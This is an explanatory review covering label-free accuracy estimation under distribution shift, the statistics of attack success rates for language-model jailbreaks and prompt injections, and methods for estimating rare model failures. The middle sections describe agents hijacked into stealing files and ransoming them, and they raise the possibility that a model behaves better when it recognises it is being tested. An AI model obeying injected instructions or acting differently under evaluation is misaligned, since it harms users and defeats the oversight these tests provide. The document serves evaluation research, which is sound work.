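A hospital that installs a new scanner soon has thousands of new images but may have no expert free to label them. Estimating how often its classifier is right on these images without labels is called unsupervised accuracy estimation. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) allows the estimator to use the fixed model, labeled data from the old conditions and unlabeled data from the new ones to produce one number for the whole dataset. *Leveraging Gradients for Unsupervised Accuracy Estimation under Distribution Shift* (Xie, Odonnat and colleagues) proposes GdScore, which computes that number from a gradient.

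### How GdScore works

1. Classify every new image and note its largest softmax probability.
2. If that probability is above 0.5, use the predicted class as the image's label. Otherwise, draw a label at random from all the classes.
3. Average the cross-entropy loss over all the images.
4. Compute the gradient of this average with respect to the last layer's weights, with entries g₁, g₂ and so on.
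5. Combine the entries into one number:

GdScore = (|g₁|^0.3 + |g₂|^0.3 + …)^(1/0.3)

A high score is supposed to mean low accuracy, because a confident prediction is close to its own label and produces a small gradient. Images the network is unsure about get random labels, because using its predictions as labels would treat them all as correct. In a two-class problem, the largest probability is never below 0.5, so random labels are almost never used.

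The exponent of 0.3 gives small entries more influence than an ordinary norm does. A gradient with two entries of 0.5 scores about 5, and one with a single entry of 1 scores 1, although both have an ℓ1 norm of 1. As with other last-layer scores, computing the entries requires only the features, probabilities and labels, not a backward pass.

A large set of very unsure predictions may add little to the score. Xie and colleagues expect images the model is unsure about to produce large gradients, because the weights would have to change a lot to fit them, but this holds only for individual images. If the model gives three classes probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, the absolute differences from a randomly drawn label add up to 1.2 or 1.4. Over thousands of similar images, the random labels average out to a uniform label, and the total drops to about 0.13.

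### What the theorem proves

Let L(w) be the average cross-entropy on the new data, computed with the true labels, when the last layer has weights w and the earlier layers stay fixed. For any two sets of weights a and b, the theorem states that

|L(a) − L(b)| ≤ (the larger of the gradient norms at a and b) × (size of a − b)

where the second size is the dual of the gradient norm. The proof uses the fact that L is a convex function of the last layer's weights, so its graph never falls below a tangent. L(a) − L(b) is then at most the gradient at a multiplied by a − b, and Hölder's inequality limits that product. Swapping a and b gives the other direction.

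If the gradients at a and b are small, the loss changes little between them. But we can't infer from this how high the loss is or how accurate the network is. Suppose two equally common classes have become indistinguishable in the new data, and the network gives each a probability of 0.5. The gradient is then zero, even though the accuracy is 50%.

GdScore also replaces the true labels with assigned ones. Suppose a two-class network gives the wrong class a probability of 0.99 for an image. The absolute differences between the network's probabilities and the label add up to 1.98 with the true label but 0.02 with the predicted one. The theorem's gradient is therefore large for this image, while GdScore's is tiny.

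The theorem requires a norm with an exponent of at least 1, but GdScore uses 0.3. The paper adds a remark about smaller exponents, but its proof applies an inequality for nonnegative numbers to weights and gradients, which can be negative. The proof arrives at two inequalities that can both hold only if the gradient is zero.

Under another theorem, the gradient norm is at most the average, over images, of the feature size times one minus the probability of the true class. The derivation omits the gradients for the wrong classes, so with an ℓ1 norm this upper bound should be twice as large. The corrected bound still shrinks to zero as predictions become perfect. But an upper bound cannot show that an inaccurate network has a large gradient, so the support for GdScore comes from experiments.

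### Results on 11 benchmarks

Xie and colleagues tested three convolutional networks on 11 benchmarks. Four benchmarks add artificial damage such as blur at five strengths, four contain new sub-classes of known classes, and three involve natural changes, such as photographs of the same kinds of object from a different source. They compared GdScore with eight other scores, of which four are the most common:

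- Average confidence is the mean of the largest softmax probabilities.
- Average thresholded confidence (ATC), from Garg and colleagues, picks a threshold so that the share of old images above it equals the accuracy on those images. The share of new images above the same threshold is the estimated accuracy.
- Agreement is the share of new images on which two separately trained networks give the same answer.
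- Projection norm (ProjNorm), which Yu, Yang and colleagues (2022) propose in *Predicting Out-of-Distribution Error with the Projection Norm*, labels the new images with the network's own predictions and trains a fresh network on them. It then measures how far the weights end up from those of a reference network trained on old images.

The table gives R² between each score and the true error over a benchmark's test sets, averaged over the three networks.

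| Benchmark | Average confidence | ATC | Agreement | ProjNorm | GdScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, damaged | 0.936 | 0.946 | 0.927 | 0.985 | 0.991 |
| ImageNet, damaged | 0.981 | 0.976 | – | 0.980 | 0.986 |
| Living-17 (new sub-classes) | 0.907 | 0.948 | 0.623 | 0.913 | 0.930 |
| Office-31 (natural) | 0.493 | 0.593 | 0.006 | 0.162 | 0.608 |
| Office-Home (natural) | 0.768 | 0.480 | 0.071 | 0.135 | 0.837 |
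| Camelyon17 (natural) | 0.944 | 0.942 | 0.982 | 0.737 | 0.998 |

GdScore was the most consistent of the nine, but ATC did better on Living-17, and a score that measures how well the predicted classes separate in feature space did slightly better on Office-31 and CIFAR-10. GdScore's average Spearman correlation was at least 0.97 on every benchmark with artificial damage or new sub-classes, 0.92 on Office-Home and 0.83 on Office-31.

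On Camelyon17, a collection of tissue slides, the Spearman correlation was 1. But every Spearman value reported for that benchmark is 0.5 or 1, which suggests only three test sets. The paper reports absolute values, so with three test sets, a score unrelated to accuracy would reach 1 a third of the time. The Office-31 values are consistent with six test sets. The paper therefore provides the least evidence for natural shifts, which matter most to the hospital.

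Using 0.5 rather than another threshold makes little difference on damaged CIFAR-10 images, where R² for one network stayed between 0.959 and 0.972 for every threshold from 0 to 0.9. The choice matters much more on Office-31, where R² was 0.495 at a threshold of 0, which uses predicted labels for every image. R² rose to 0.685 at 0.4, then fell to 0.667 at 0.5 and 0.114 at 0.8. Without labels for the new images, a user cannot check which threshold works on them.

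Gradients from other layers did not help much. For a ResNet-18 on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, R² was 0.880 with the first block of layers, 0.986 with the last layer and 0.983 with all layers. For a vision transformer, R² was 0.953 with a middle block and 0.948 with the last layer. The special labels may not be essential. GradNorm uses a uniform label for every image, and its R² on seven datasets was only 0.005 to 0.08 lower than GdScore's.

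### Confident errors and altered images

GdScore can't detect an error that the network makes with full confidence, because the predicted label then produces almost no gradient. The method therefore depends on confidence falling along with accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the average gap between the two was under 1 percentage point for ordinary images and 3 points for the most strongly brightened ones. On one Office-31 test set it was 44 points, which may help explain the weaker results there. *MaNo* (Xie, Odonnat and colleagues, 2024), a later paper on scores computed from logits, also reports that overconfidence biases such scores, especially under natural shifts.

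An attacker can produce confident errors on purpose. Yu, Yang and colleagues altered every CIFAR-10 test image with a 20-step PGD attack, and at a budget of 8 levels the network misclassified all of them. They converted each method's score into an error rate using a straight line fitted on artificially damaged images. ProjNorm predicted an error of 28.1%, and all the other methods they tested predicted less than 0%. They did not test the newer GdScore, but it would probably fail in the same way. If the attack pushes the wrong class to a probability of 0.99, the attacked images will have smaller gradients than ordinary ones, and the estimated accuracy will go up.

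### Class balance and canceling gradients

GdScore averages the gradients before measuring their size, so gradients with opposite signs cancel. Suppose a two-class network has three features. Image P has features (1, 1, 0), and the network predicts class A with a probability of 0.6. Image Q has features (1, 0, 1), and the network predicts class B, also with 0.6. The gradients for class A's weights are:

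| Images | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | −0.4 | −0.4 | 0 |
| Q | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Average of P and Q | 0 | −0.2 | 0.2 |
| Average of P and another P | −0.4 | −0.4 | 0 |

The gradients for class B are the same with opposite signs. A dataset of only images like P has twice the score of an even mix, whether the score uses an ℓ1 norm or GdScore's exponent of 0.3. Yet the network is equally confident on both datasets and may be equally accurate. A hospital that starts to see more patients with one disease could therefore get a warning about a classifier that works as well as before.

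Other estimators have related problems. Yu, Yang and colleagues found that ProjNorm typically overestimates the error when class frequencies change. In *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals*, Deng, Tu and colleagues (2025) tested 12 scores, including the nuclear norm, which is high when a network's predictions are both confident and spread over many classes. The nuclear norm became less reliable when the rarest class had less than 40% as many images as the most common one. Average confidence remained reliable at every level of imbalance they tested.

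Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues point out in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) that networks trained on unbalanced data tend to be overconfident about common classes and underconfident about rare ones. To correct for this when estimating accuracy, they adjust the confidence separately for each class, using labeled data from before the shift. They report a 43% lower estimation error on real-world classification tasks. Another approach uses the class frequencies in the training data as a reference. In *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026), such a method mostly came within 10 percentage points of the true error rate, but the reference could be wrong if the class frequencies have changed since training.

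### From a correlation to an accuracy

To convert a GdScore into an accuracy estimate, someone has to collect several labeled shifted datasets, compute the score and true accuracy on each, and fit a line. Suppose three foggy datasets have scores of 2, 4 and 6 and accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70%. The fitted line is accuracy (%) = 100 − 5 × score, so a new dataset with a score of 5 gets an estimate of 75%.

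This works only if the new shift follows the same line. If images from the new scanner follow 85 − 5 × score, their true accuracy is 60%. R² is 1 for both the fog and the scanner, because each R² is calculated from a separate line fitted to that shift's true accuracies. A high R² on a benchmark therefore does not show that a line fitted to one kind of shift works for another. *Leveraging Gradient Information for Out-of-Domain Performance Estimations* (Khramtsova et al., 2025) reports that the accuracy of such linear predictors depends strongly on the shift.

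R² is also a poor guide to the size of the errors unless we know how much the accuracies vary. If the accuracies have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, an R² of 0.96 still leaves a typical error of 20 × √0.04, or 4 points.

Deng and colleagues fitted lines on artificially damaged images and checked them on real shifts, which is closer to what a user needs. The real datasets fell close to the line for the nuclear norm, but two of them, a set of sketches and a set of objects in unusual settings, were clearly off the line for ATC. The fit for confidence scores also depended heavily on the network. On damaged ImageNet images, ATC had an R² of 0.977 for a vision transformer and 0.409 for ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional design, while the nuclear norm had 0.991 and 0.967.

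In *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) instead measured the average difference, in percentage points, between estimated and true error rates on 18 groups of test sets. Their own method, FRAP, also uses the predictions of a separate model trained on a wide range of images.

| Method | Average over 18 groups | Best group | Worst group |
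|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 14.9 | 6.0 | 31.3 |
| Average confidence | 12.3 | 2.0 | 22.1 |
| ProjNorm | 10.5 | 5.0 | 22.2 |
| ATC | 8.5 | 2.5 | 19.5 |
| FRAP | 6.5 | 2.1 | 12.4 |

Neither comparison includes GdScore, so the evidence for its advantage over newer methods comes mainly from its inventors' own tests. In those tests, it had a higher R² than the nuclear norm on Office-Home and Camelyon17 with all three networks, but a lower R² on two of the benchmarks with new sub-classes.

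Garg and colleagues prove that identifying the accuracy on shifted data is, in general, as hard as identifying the best possible classifier, so every estimator depends on assumptions about the shift. A common assumption, according to *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026), is that the relation between inputs and correct labels has not changed. If doctors redefine a disease, the correct labels change but the images do not, so every score computed from those images stays the same even if the accuracy changes.

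A small labeled sample avoids these assumptions. With 50 randomly chosen new images, the classifier's measured accuracy differs from its true accuracy by at most 5.6 points on average, less than FRAP's 6.5. Label-free estimates are therefore most useful where even 50 labels are hard to get, or where conditions change too often to label a new sample each time.

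## What attack success rates say about language models

An image classifier's errors are easy to count once the correct labels are known. Language models, however, write free text, and their developers often worry less about mistakes than about outputs the model should never produce, such as instructions for building a weapon. The usual measure of a language model's vulnerability is the attack success rate, which is the share of attack attempts, or of attacked test cases, that a judge counts as having produced the unwanted output. The judge can be a person, a list of phrases or another model.

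### Why evaluators count successes instead of measuring distances

An evaluator of image classifiers can limit how much each pixel changes and be fairly confident that a person would still see the same picture. With text, *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* (2018) points out, the distance between two inputs is unclear because text consists of discrete symbols. The number of changed words doesn't reliably show how much the meaning has changed. Deleting a negation can reverse a sentence's meaning, as *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2019) notes, while a paraphrase can replace every word and keep the meaning.

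Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, give a more basic reason for using attack success rates with language models. The right label for a picture depends on what it shows, so evaluators must limit how much an attacker can change it. Otherwise, replacing a cat with a dog would count as an attack. With a language model, instructions for building a weapon are unwanted whatever the user typed, so an attacker may write anything, and there is no original input from which to measure a distance. Minimal adversarial distance and certified radius then have no obvious meaning, so evaluators try attacks and count how many work.

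### What fixes the number

An attack success rate depends on the model and on the rest of the test, which includes the model's settings, the set of requests, the attacks, the number of attempts, and the judge.

The *Technical Blog* (2025) of the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) describes tests of an agent, a model that carries out tasks with software tools. Evaluators tried to make the agent, which ran on a 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, carry out five malicious tasks, and succeeded 57% of the time on average. This average is a poor guide to the likely damage because the tasks ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing files and demanding a ransom, and attacks succeeded far more often on some than on others.

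The choice of attack made a larger difference. In one of the test environments, the strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, and the strongest attack developed for this model succeeded 81% of the time. Even a single attack can be configured in many ways. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (Maple, Kumar and Tapwal, 2026) reports that the best configuration of one attack succeeded on 69% of requests to a small model, but 88% of requests were vulnerable to at least one configuration.

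The same model's attack success rate can range from zero to more than half, depending on the test conditions. VentureBeat reports that an attack on Claude Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6%, or 57.1% with added safeguards.

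Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, used different judges to decide whether attacks had succeeded. They ran eight attacks on three small models with 50 harmful requests. One judge counted any response as a success if it contained none of the refusal phrases on a list. Another was a language model that checked for refusal and rated how specific and convincing the answer was. One attack had a success rate of 96.0% with the phrase list and 2.7% with the model judge, which moved it from first to last among the eight. Nguyen and colleagues read 50 of its responses from one model and found that 31 only restated the request in English.

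### One attempt or a hundred

Suppose each attempt on any request has an independent 1% chance of success. The attack success rate is 1% with one attempt per request and 1 − 0.99ᴷ with *K* attempts, which is about 63% for 100 attempts. The model and the 1% elicitation probability of each request are the same in both tests.

How fast the attack success rate grows with more attempts depends on how the risk is spread over the requests. The three invented models below all have a 1% rate with a single attempt.

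| Chance of success per attempt | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% on every request | 1% | 9.6% | 63% |
| 10% on a tenth of the requests, zero on the rest | 1% | 6.5% | 10% |
| 100% on one request in a hundred, zero on the rest | 1% | 1% | 1% |

Real models seem to fall between these extremes. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports the security firm Gray Swan's tests of whether instructions hidden in material that the model reads can take it over. The attack success rate was 4.7% with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the rate would be 38% with ten attempts and 99% with 100, so some cases were probably much harder to attack than others. Evaluators therefore can't calculate the rate after many attempts from the single-attempt rate alone. They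 have to measure it, or extrapolate from the elicitation probabilities of a sample of requests.

An attack success rate also depends on its denominator. Anthropic reports a rate of 1.4% for the same model in a browser with improved safeguards, even though the attacker had 100 attempts in each environment. That figure is the share of all attacks that succeeded, not the share of environments in which at least one did. The two tests also differed in other ways, so the 1.4% and the 63% don't contradict each other.

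### When two rates can be compared

In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that many published comparisons of attack success rates do not support claims about which model is safer or which attack is stronger. They treat each rate as an estimate of a probability in a wider population of requests and attacks. They say two rates can be meaningfully compared if the two probabilities are comparable quantities (conceptual coherence) and each test measures its probability accurately (measurement validity).

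Chouldechova and colleagues' main example of an incoherent comparison is a study that reported success rates of 89% for its new attack and 31% for an established one. The researchers generated 392 responses to each request for the new attack and used a scoring model to pick one for the judge, but generated only one response for the established attack. If each response had a 1% chance of success, at least one of 392 would succeed 98% of the time, so the number of tries could account for much of the gap. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to comparing two-year survival under one medical treatment with three-year survival under another.

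Researchers tested how often simply repeating a request succeeds without any attack. They sent 160 requests from an earlier comparison of 17 attacks, unaltered and 50 times each, to Llama 2 7B, which had looked like one of the safest models. For 83% of the requests, at least one response counted as a success. The best of the 17 attacks had reached 88% with about as many attempts, and most results for the other attacks were below 60%. The comparison is rough because the judges were not identical and the experiment used a setting that makes the model's choice of words unusually random. Still, anyone who proposes a new attack should show that it beats plain repetition with the same number of attempts.

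Some of the 160 "harmful" requests are harmless, so the 83% doesn't measure danger either. One request asks for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues found that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for only one of the ten requests about political activities.

Even when the requests and attempts are identical, a judge's errors can make equally safe models look different. If attacks truly succeed at a rate *a*, the measured rate is on average

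(share of real successes the judge counts) × *a* + (share of real failures the judge counts) × (1 − *a*)

Suppose half of the attacks on each of two models succeed. On the first model, the judge counts 90% of the successful attacks and 30% of the failed ones as successes, so the measured success rate is 60%. On the second, it counts 76% and 16%, so the measured rate is 46%. The judge is right 80% of the time on both models, so reporting its overall accuracy would not reveal that its errors caused the gap.

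The automated judges used to measure attack success can be very inaccurate. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) examines 6,642 responses that one automated judge had marked as harmful. Human labelers agreed in only 1,437 cases, or 22%. Four other automated judges then rated a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, and their accuracy was often close to the 50% expected from guessing. For one judge and one model, the AUROC ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 depending on the attack. These figures overstate how inaccurate the judges would be in a complete test, because the sample left out every response that the first judge had marked as safe, including plain refusals, which are easy to classify.

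False alarms also accumulate over attempts. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses, a safe model will appear to fail on 63% of requests after 100 attempts at each. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, an attack that samples many responses had the highest success rate, but it had the lowest after the researchers multiplied each attack's rate by the share of its flagged responses that humans had confirmed. This correction is crude, because a request with several flagged responses is more likely to include a real success than a request with one.

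### How the definition of harm changes the result

A judge's accuracy can be measured only against a definition of harm. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 papers on red teaming, which means testing a system by attacking it. Five developed their own definition of harm, 23 gave none, and most of the others took one from earlier work or left the definition to the judge.

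Wan and colleagues applied eight automated judges to the same 1,040 responses, 520 from each of two Llama models under the same attack. The measured attack success rates ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. Two of the judges disagreed about which model was more vulnerable, while a human annotator found little difference.

| Judge | Llama 2 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Human annotator | 4.2% | 5.0% |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% |
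| OpenAI Moderation | 3.5% | 7.7% |

The HarmBench classifier missed 16 of the 26 successes that the annotator found for Llama 3, and 14 of those 16 were answers to requests for misinformation, such as fake news. OpenAI Moderation, which rates only the response and not the request, flagged 34 Llama 3 responses that the annotator did not count as successes. Thirty-two of these appear to be refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or other weapons.

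Some disagreements between judges come from errors, such as counting a refusal as a successful attack because it mentions a bomb. Others come from different definitions of success. A judge may count any output that does what the request said, or only output that could plausibly hurt someone. A fake news story too absurd to deceive a reader follows the request but is unlikely to hurt anyone, so it counts only under the first definition. The success rate also depends on the cutoff used on a rating scale. With one judge's scores from 1 to 5, counting scores of 3 or higher as successes gave a rate of 4.6%, and counting only scores of 5 gave 1.3%.

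All eight judges agreed on 928 of the 1,040 responses, but the other 112 contain 39 of the 48 successes that the annotator found. When successes are rare, high overall agreement mostly reflects easy refusals. The annotator's labels came from a single person and may contain errors, but the judges' disagreements with each other don't depend on them.

### What zero failures show

Sometimes every attack fails. If each of *n* independent tests has a probability *p* of failure (here, a successful attack), the chance that the model passes them all is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance drops to 5%:

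upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

After 1,000 tests with no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.3%, or 3,000 failures in a million uses. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on Claude Opus 5 in a browser had a success rate of zero across 129 scenarios. If the scenarios were independent, the true rate could still be as high as 2.3% by the same bound.

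Testing one response per request can miss failures that appear when a model is sampled repeatedly, as data from Nguyen and colleagues show. They sent their 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 without any attack. With one response per request, none of their three judges counted any successes, which gives an upper bound of about 6% on the success rate. With 100 responses per request, the model judge counted at least one success on half of the requests, and an informal check by hand put the share at about 42%. A 0.7% chance of success per response, the same for every request, would be enough to reach 50%.

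*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates how strongly such results should change someone's mind. Suppose a model fails either at some rate or at half that rate. The table shows how far the result of 520 independent tests, the number in a widely used set of harmful requests, shifts the odds between the two rates.

| Possible failure rates | No failures | One failure |
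|---|---|---|
| 1% or 0.5% | 14 times toward the lower rate | 6.8 times toward the lower rate |
| 0.1% or 0.05% | 1.3 times toward the lower rate | 1.5 times toward the higher rate |
| 0.01% or 0.005% | 1.03 times toward the lower rate | 1.9 times toward the higher rate |

A clean result, meaning no failures, is strong evidence about common failures but almost no evidence about rare ones. Kaur uses this to defend safety benchmarks against the charge that they are worthless, and emphasizes that a clean result on 520 tests is stronger evidence than a single failure when the failure rate is above about 0.13%. This is correct but easy to misread, because at a rate of 1% we would expect about five failures, so a single failure is also good news (first row). A single failure is bad news but weaker evidence than a clean result only for rates between about 0.13% and 0.27%.

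A single confirmed failure shows that the model can produce the output, but a test that finds no failures doesn't show whether it can.

### Where more tests do not help

More tests would in principle help with rare failures, but the number needed soon becomes impractical. Kaur calculates that if the higher of the two rates is below about 14 in a million, even 100,000 clean tests cannot halve the odds of that rate. In other cases, the number of tests is not the obstacle.

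Evaluators often write many requests from a few templates, and requests from the same template tend to succeed or fail together. Kaur applies a standard correction from survey sampling. With *m* requests per template and a correlation ρ between their results,

effective number of tests = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Suppose the requests come from 20 templates, and the correlation between outcomes within a template is 0.1. Then 500 requests give about as precise an estimate of the attack success rate as 147 independent ones, and 5,000 requests about as precise an estimate as 193. Adding more requests from these templates can't raise the equivalent number of independent requests above 200.

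A clean result also puts an upper limit on the failure rate only for requests like the ones in the test. Passing more tests of the same kind does not limit the rate for other requests. Kaur compared two popular sets of harmful requests with 9,089 real user queries and found that the test requests resembled each other more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. Those queries come from ordinary use, so the comparison does not show whether the tests resemble real attacks.

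A test can be uninformative because its attacks succeed even against acceptably safe models. Suppose a red-teaming campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptably safe ones. If it fails against a new model, the odds that the model is safe rise ninefold. If it instead succeeds against 90% of both kinds, failure is equally likely for each, so even repeated failures don't change the odds. Evaluators therefore can't judge a test by a high attack success rate alone. They also need to know how often it succeeds against models they would accept.

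Finally, a model might recognize that it is being tested and behave better than it does in use. The measured attack success rate would then be too low, and repeating the test would make the estimate more precise without correcting this error.

### The case for these rates as stress tests

Many of these objections concern treating an attack success rate as a failure rate in real use, or comparing rates from different tests. They matter less when the aim is to find weaknesses. One confirmed success proves that a weakness exists, and the developer can start fixing it without knowing how often real users would run into it. Chouldechova and colleagues exempt this kind of red teaming from their criticism. Rando and colleagues also see value in demonstrating an attack when the potential harm is clear and immediate, even if nobody can quantify it precisely. CAISI helped analyze a public competition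 in which over 400 people made more than 250,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 leading models. At least one attempt succeeded against each model.

Attack success rates are also informative when an evaluator changes only the model. The Decoder reports that in a Gray Swan test with 15 attempts, the success rate fell from 5.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5. If the test was otherwise the same and the judge made similar errors on both models, this is good evidence that the newer model resists those attacks better.

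A low attack success rate is weaker evidence about attacks outside the test than about those in it. The agent in CAISI's 2025 report resisted known attacks much better than its predecessor, but it was less resistant to new attacks that evaluators developed for it. Rando and colleagues argue that newer models may be harder to attack on average while the worst case has barely improved. A stress test therefore needs new attacks for each new model, and evaluators should report the number of attempts and the effort involved.

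## Estimating the probability of failures too rare to observe

If a model fails on one input in a billion, a million random tests will almost certainly find no failures. That result gives a 95% upper bound on the failure rate of about three in a million, which is too loose to distinguish this model from one that fails on one input in a trillion.

A handful of observed failures gives only a rough estimate of the failure rate. If *n* independent tests each have a small probability *p* of failure, the relative standard error of the measured rate is about 1/√(np). If *p* is one in a billion, four billion tests would find about four failures, which gives a relative standard error of about 50%. Reducing it to 10% would take about 100 failures, and therefore about 100 billion tests.

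Importance sampling, multilevel splitting and activation extrapolation all need far fewer tests, but each relies on an assumption about where the failures are or how the network behaves near them.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling tests the network on inputs from a source that produces failures more often, then corrects for the change. If an input has probability p(x) under the original source and q(x) under the new one, a failure on it counts as p(x)/q(x) instead of 1. The estimated failure probability is the average of these counts over all tests, with non-failures counting as 0.

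Suppose a model fails only when three specific words fill the first three positions of a prompt, and each word independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of appearing in its position. The failure probability is 0.001³, or one in a billion. If we instead sample prompts from a distribution that puts each word in its position half the time, one prompt in eight causes a failure. To correct for this, we count each failure as 0.001³/0.5³, or eight billionths, and each non-failure as zero, so the expected average is still one billionth. A thousand such tests give a relative standard error of about 8%. Sampling from the original distribution would take about 140 billion tests to reach the same precision.

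The estimate is right on average if the new source can produce every failing input and the evaluator can compute both probabilities, but it may still be wrong in almost every run. Suppose a second, equally rare set of three words also causes failures, so the true probability is two in a billion. Because the new source almost never produces the second set, nearly every run of a thousand tests will give about one in a billion. The average over many runs is correct only because a very rare run includes the second set and gives an estimate millions of times too high.

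The evaluator therefore needs some idea of where the failures are, which gradients can provide. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) studies language models given random sequences of tokens, the short pieces of text that such models read and write. It estimates the probability that a chosen target token gets the highest logit as the next token.

Their first sampler computes the gradient of the target token's logit with respect to the input. For each position, this shows roughly how much each possible token would raise that logit. If *s* is the average effect of a token in some position, then

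new probability ∝ original probability × e^(s/T)

where a smaller T favors helpful tokens more strongly. The sampler draws inputs from the new source, recomputes the gradients and repeats. It treats each position separately, so it can miss failures that depend on a combination of tokens.

The second sampler takes a random walk through possible inputs, replacing one token at a time. It uses the gradient at the current input to propose each replacement, and it spends more time on inputs that give the target token a high logit. Wu and Hilton adapted this walk from an attack that searches for prompts that get around a model's refusals. They point out that any such attack can become an estimator if the ratio p(x)/q(x) can be computed.

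### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting breaks one very small probability into a product of larger ones. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, use it to estimate how often a random change within some limit makes a network fail. They need a score *s* that reaches zero when the network fails. For a classifier, this is the logit margin with its sign reversed. With levels L₁ < L₂ < … < 0,

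P(s ≥ 0) = P(s ≥ L₁) × P(s ≥ L₂, given s ≥ L₁) × …

For an image, the method could work as follows:

1. Make 1,000 randomly altered copies and compute the score of each.
2. Set the first level so that 10% of the copies reach it.
3. Discard the other copies and duplicate the survivors until there are 1,000 again.
4. Move each copy by small random steps, rejecting any step that takes it below the level.
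5. Set a higher level in the same way, and continue until the level reaches zero.

If the procedure takes nine rounds and a tenth of the copies survive each one, the estimated probability of failure is 0.1⁹, or one in a billion. No round requires estimating a probability below 10%.

The random steps in this version need no gradient, but the method assumes that the score rises on the way to a failure and that the steps can reach every region where failures occur. If the failures lie in a small pocket surrounded by low scores, the copies may all move toward higher scores elsewhere and miss it. The true probability may also be zero, and then the levels would keep approaching zero without reaching it. Because the running estimate can only fall, Webb and colleagues stop once it drops below a chosen minimum and report zero.

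This probability differs from the minimal adversarial distance. Even if only one random change in a billion causes an error, an adversarial input exists within the limit, and an attacker may find it quickly by following the gradient.

### Activation extrapolation

Importance sampling and splitting both have to find failing inputs, but a probability can sometimes be estimated without finding any. Wu and Hilton give the example of a cryptographic hash function, which turns any input into a scrambled code. Finding an input that produces a particular code is infeasible, but we can estimate how often that code will appear by treating the codes as random.

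Activation extrapolation applies similar reasoning to a network's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to its output. In the simplest version, the evaluator runs the model on ordinary inputs and records how far the target token's logit is below the highest logit. The evaluator then fits a normal distribution to these gaps and uses it to estimate the probability that the gap is zero.

Wu and Hilton's better version, quadratic logit decomposition (QLD), splits the activations just before the last layer into two parts. One part lies along a single direction that matters for the target token, and the other is the rest. QLD then combines the first part from each input with the second part from every other input. With 65,536 inputs, this gives about 4.3 billion combinations, and the estimate is the share of them that would produce the target token.

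QLD works only if the two parts are independent. Suppose the target token appears only when both parts are unusually large, and each is large on one input in 10,000. QLD would estimate a probability of one in 100 million, but the true probability could be anywhere from zero, if the parts are never large together, to one in 10,000, if they always are. QLD chooses the parts to be uncorrelated, but their extreme values can still depend on each other. Neither version uses gradients.

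### The test on small language models

To compare these methods, Wu and Hilton needed events too rare to estimate by plain sampling on a small budget but common enough to measure with a much larger one. They used three transformers with one, two and four layers, and eight sources of random text, such as hexadecimal characters, Python code and English words. For each model and source, they ran the model on about 4.3 billion inputs and usually chose 256 target tokens with measured probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. They then allowed each estimation method about 65,536 runs of the model.

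If r is the true probability divided by the estimate, the loss is r − log r − 1. The loss is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high. The table gives the average loss over the eight sources.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Normal distribution | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
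| Importance sampling, separate positions | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Importance sampling did best, and the random walk had a clear advantage on the largest model, where combinations of tokens probably matter more. The squared errors Wu and Hilton report on a logarithmic scale imply that, for this model, the random walk was typically off by a factor of about 5, compared with 14 for the constant guess. QLD improved with a larger budget but leveled off at a worse result than importance sampling, which suggests that the independence assumption limits it.

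These results depend on rescaling each method's estimates before computing the loss, which Wu and Hilton did because the loss is infinite for an estimate of zero. They fitted the rescaling formula to the true probabilities of other target tokens, which would not be known in practice.

### When underestimates cost more

In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) repeated the test on the same models and text sources without rescaling the estimates. Both importance samplers often returned zero for the rarest tokens because they had found no input that produced them. Parulekar and Liu therefore designed a loss that stays finite when the estimate is zero and lets the user choose how much more heavily to penalize underestimates than overestimates.

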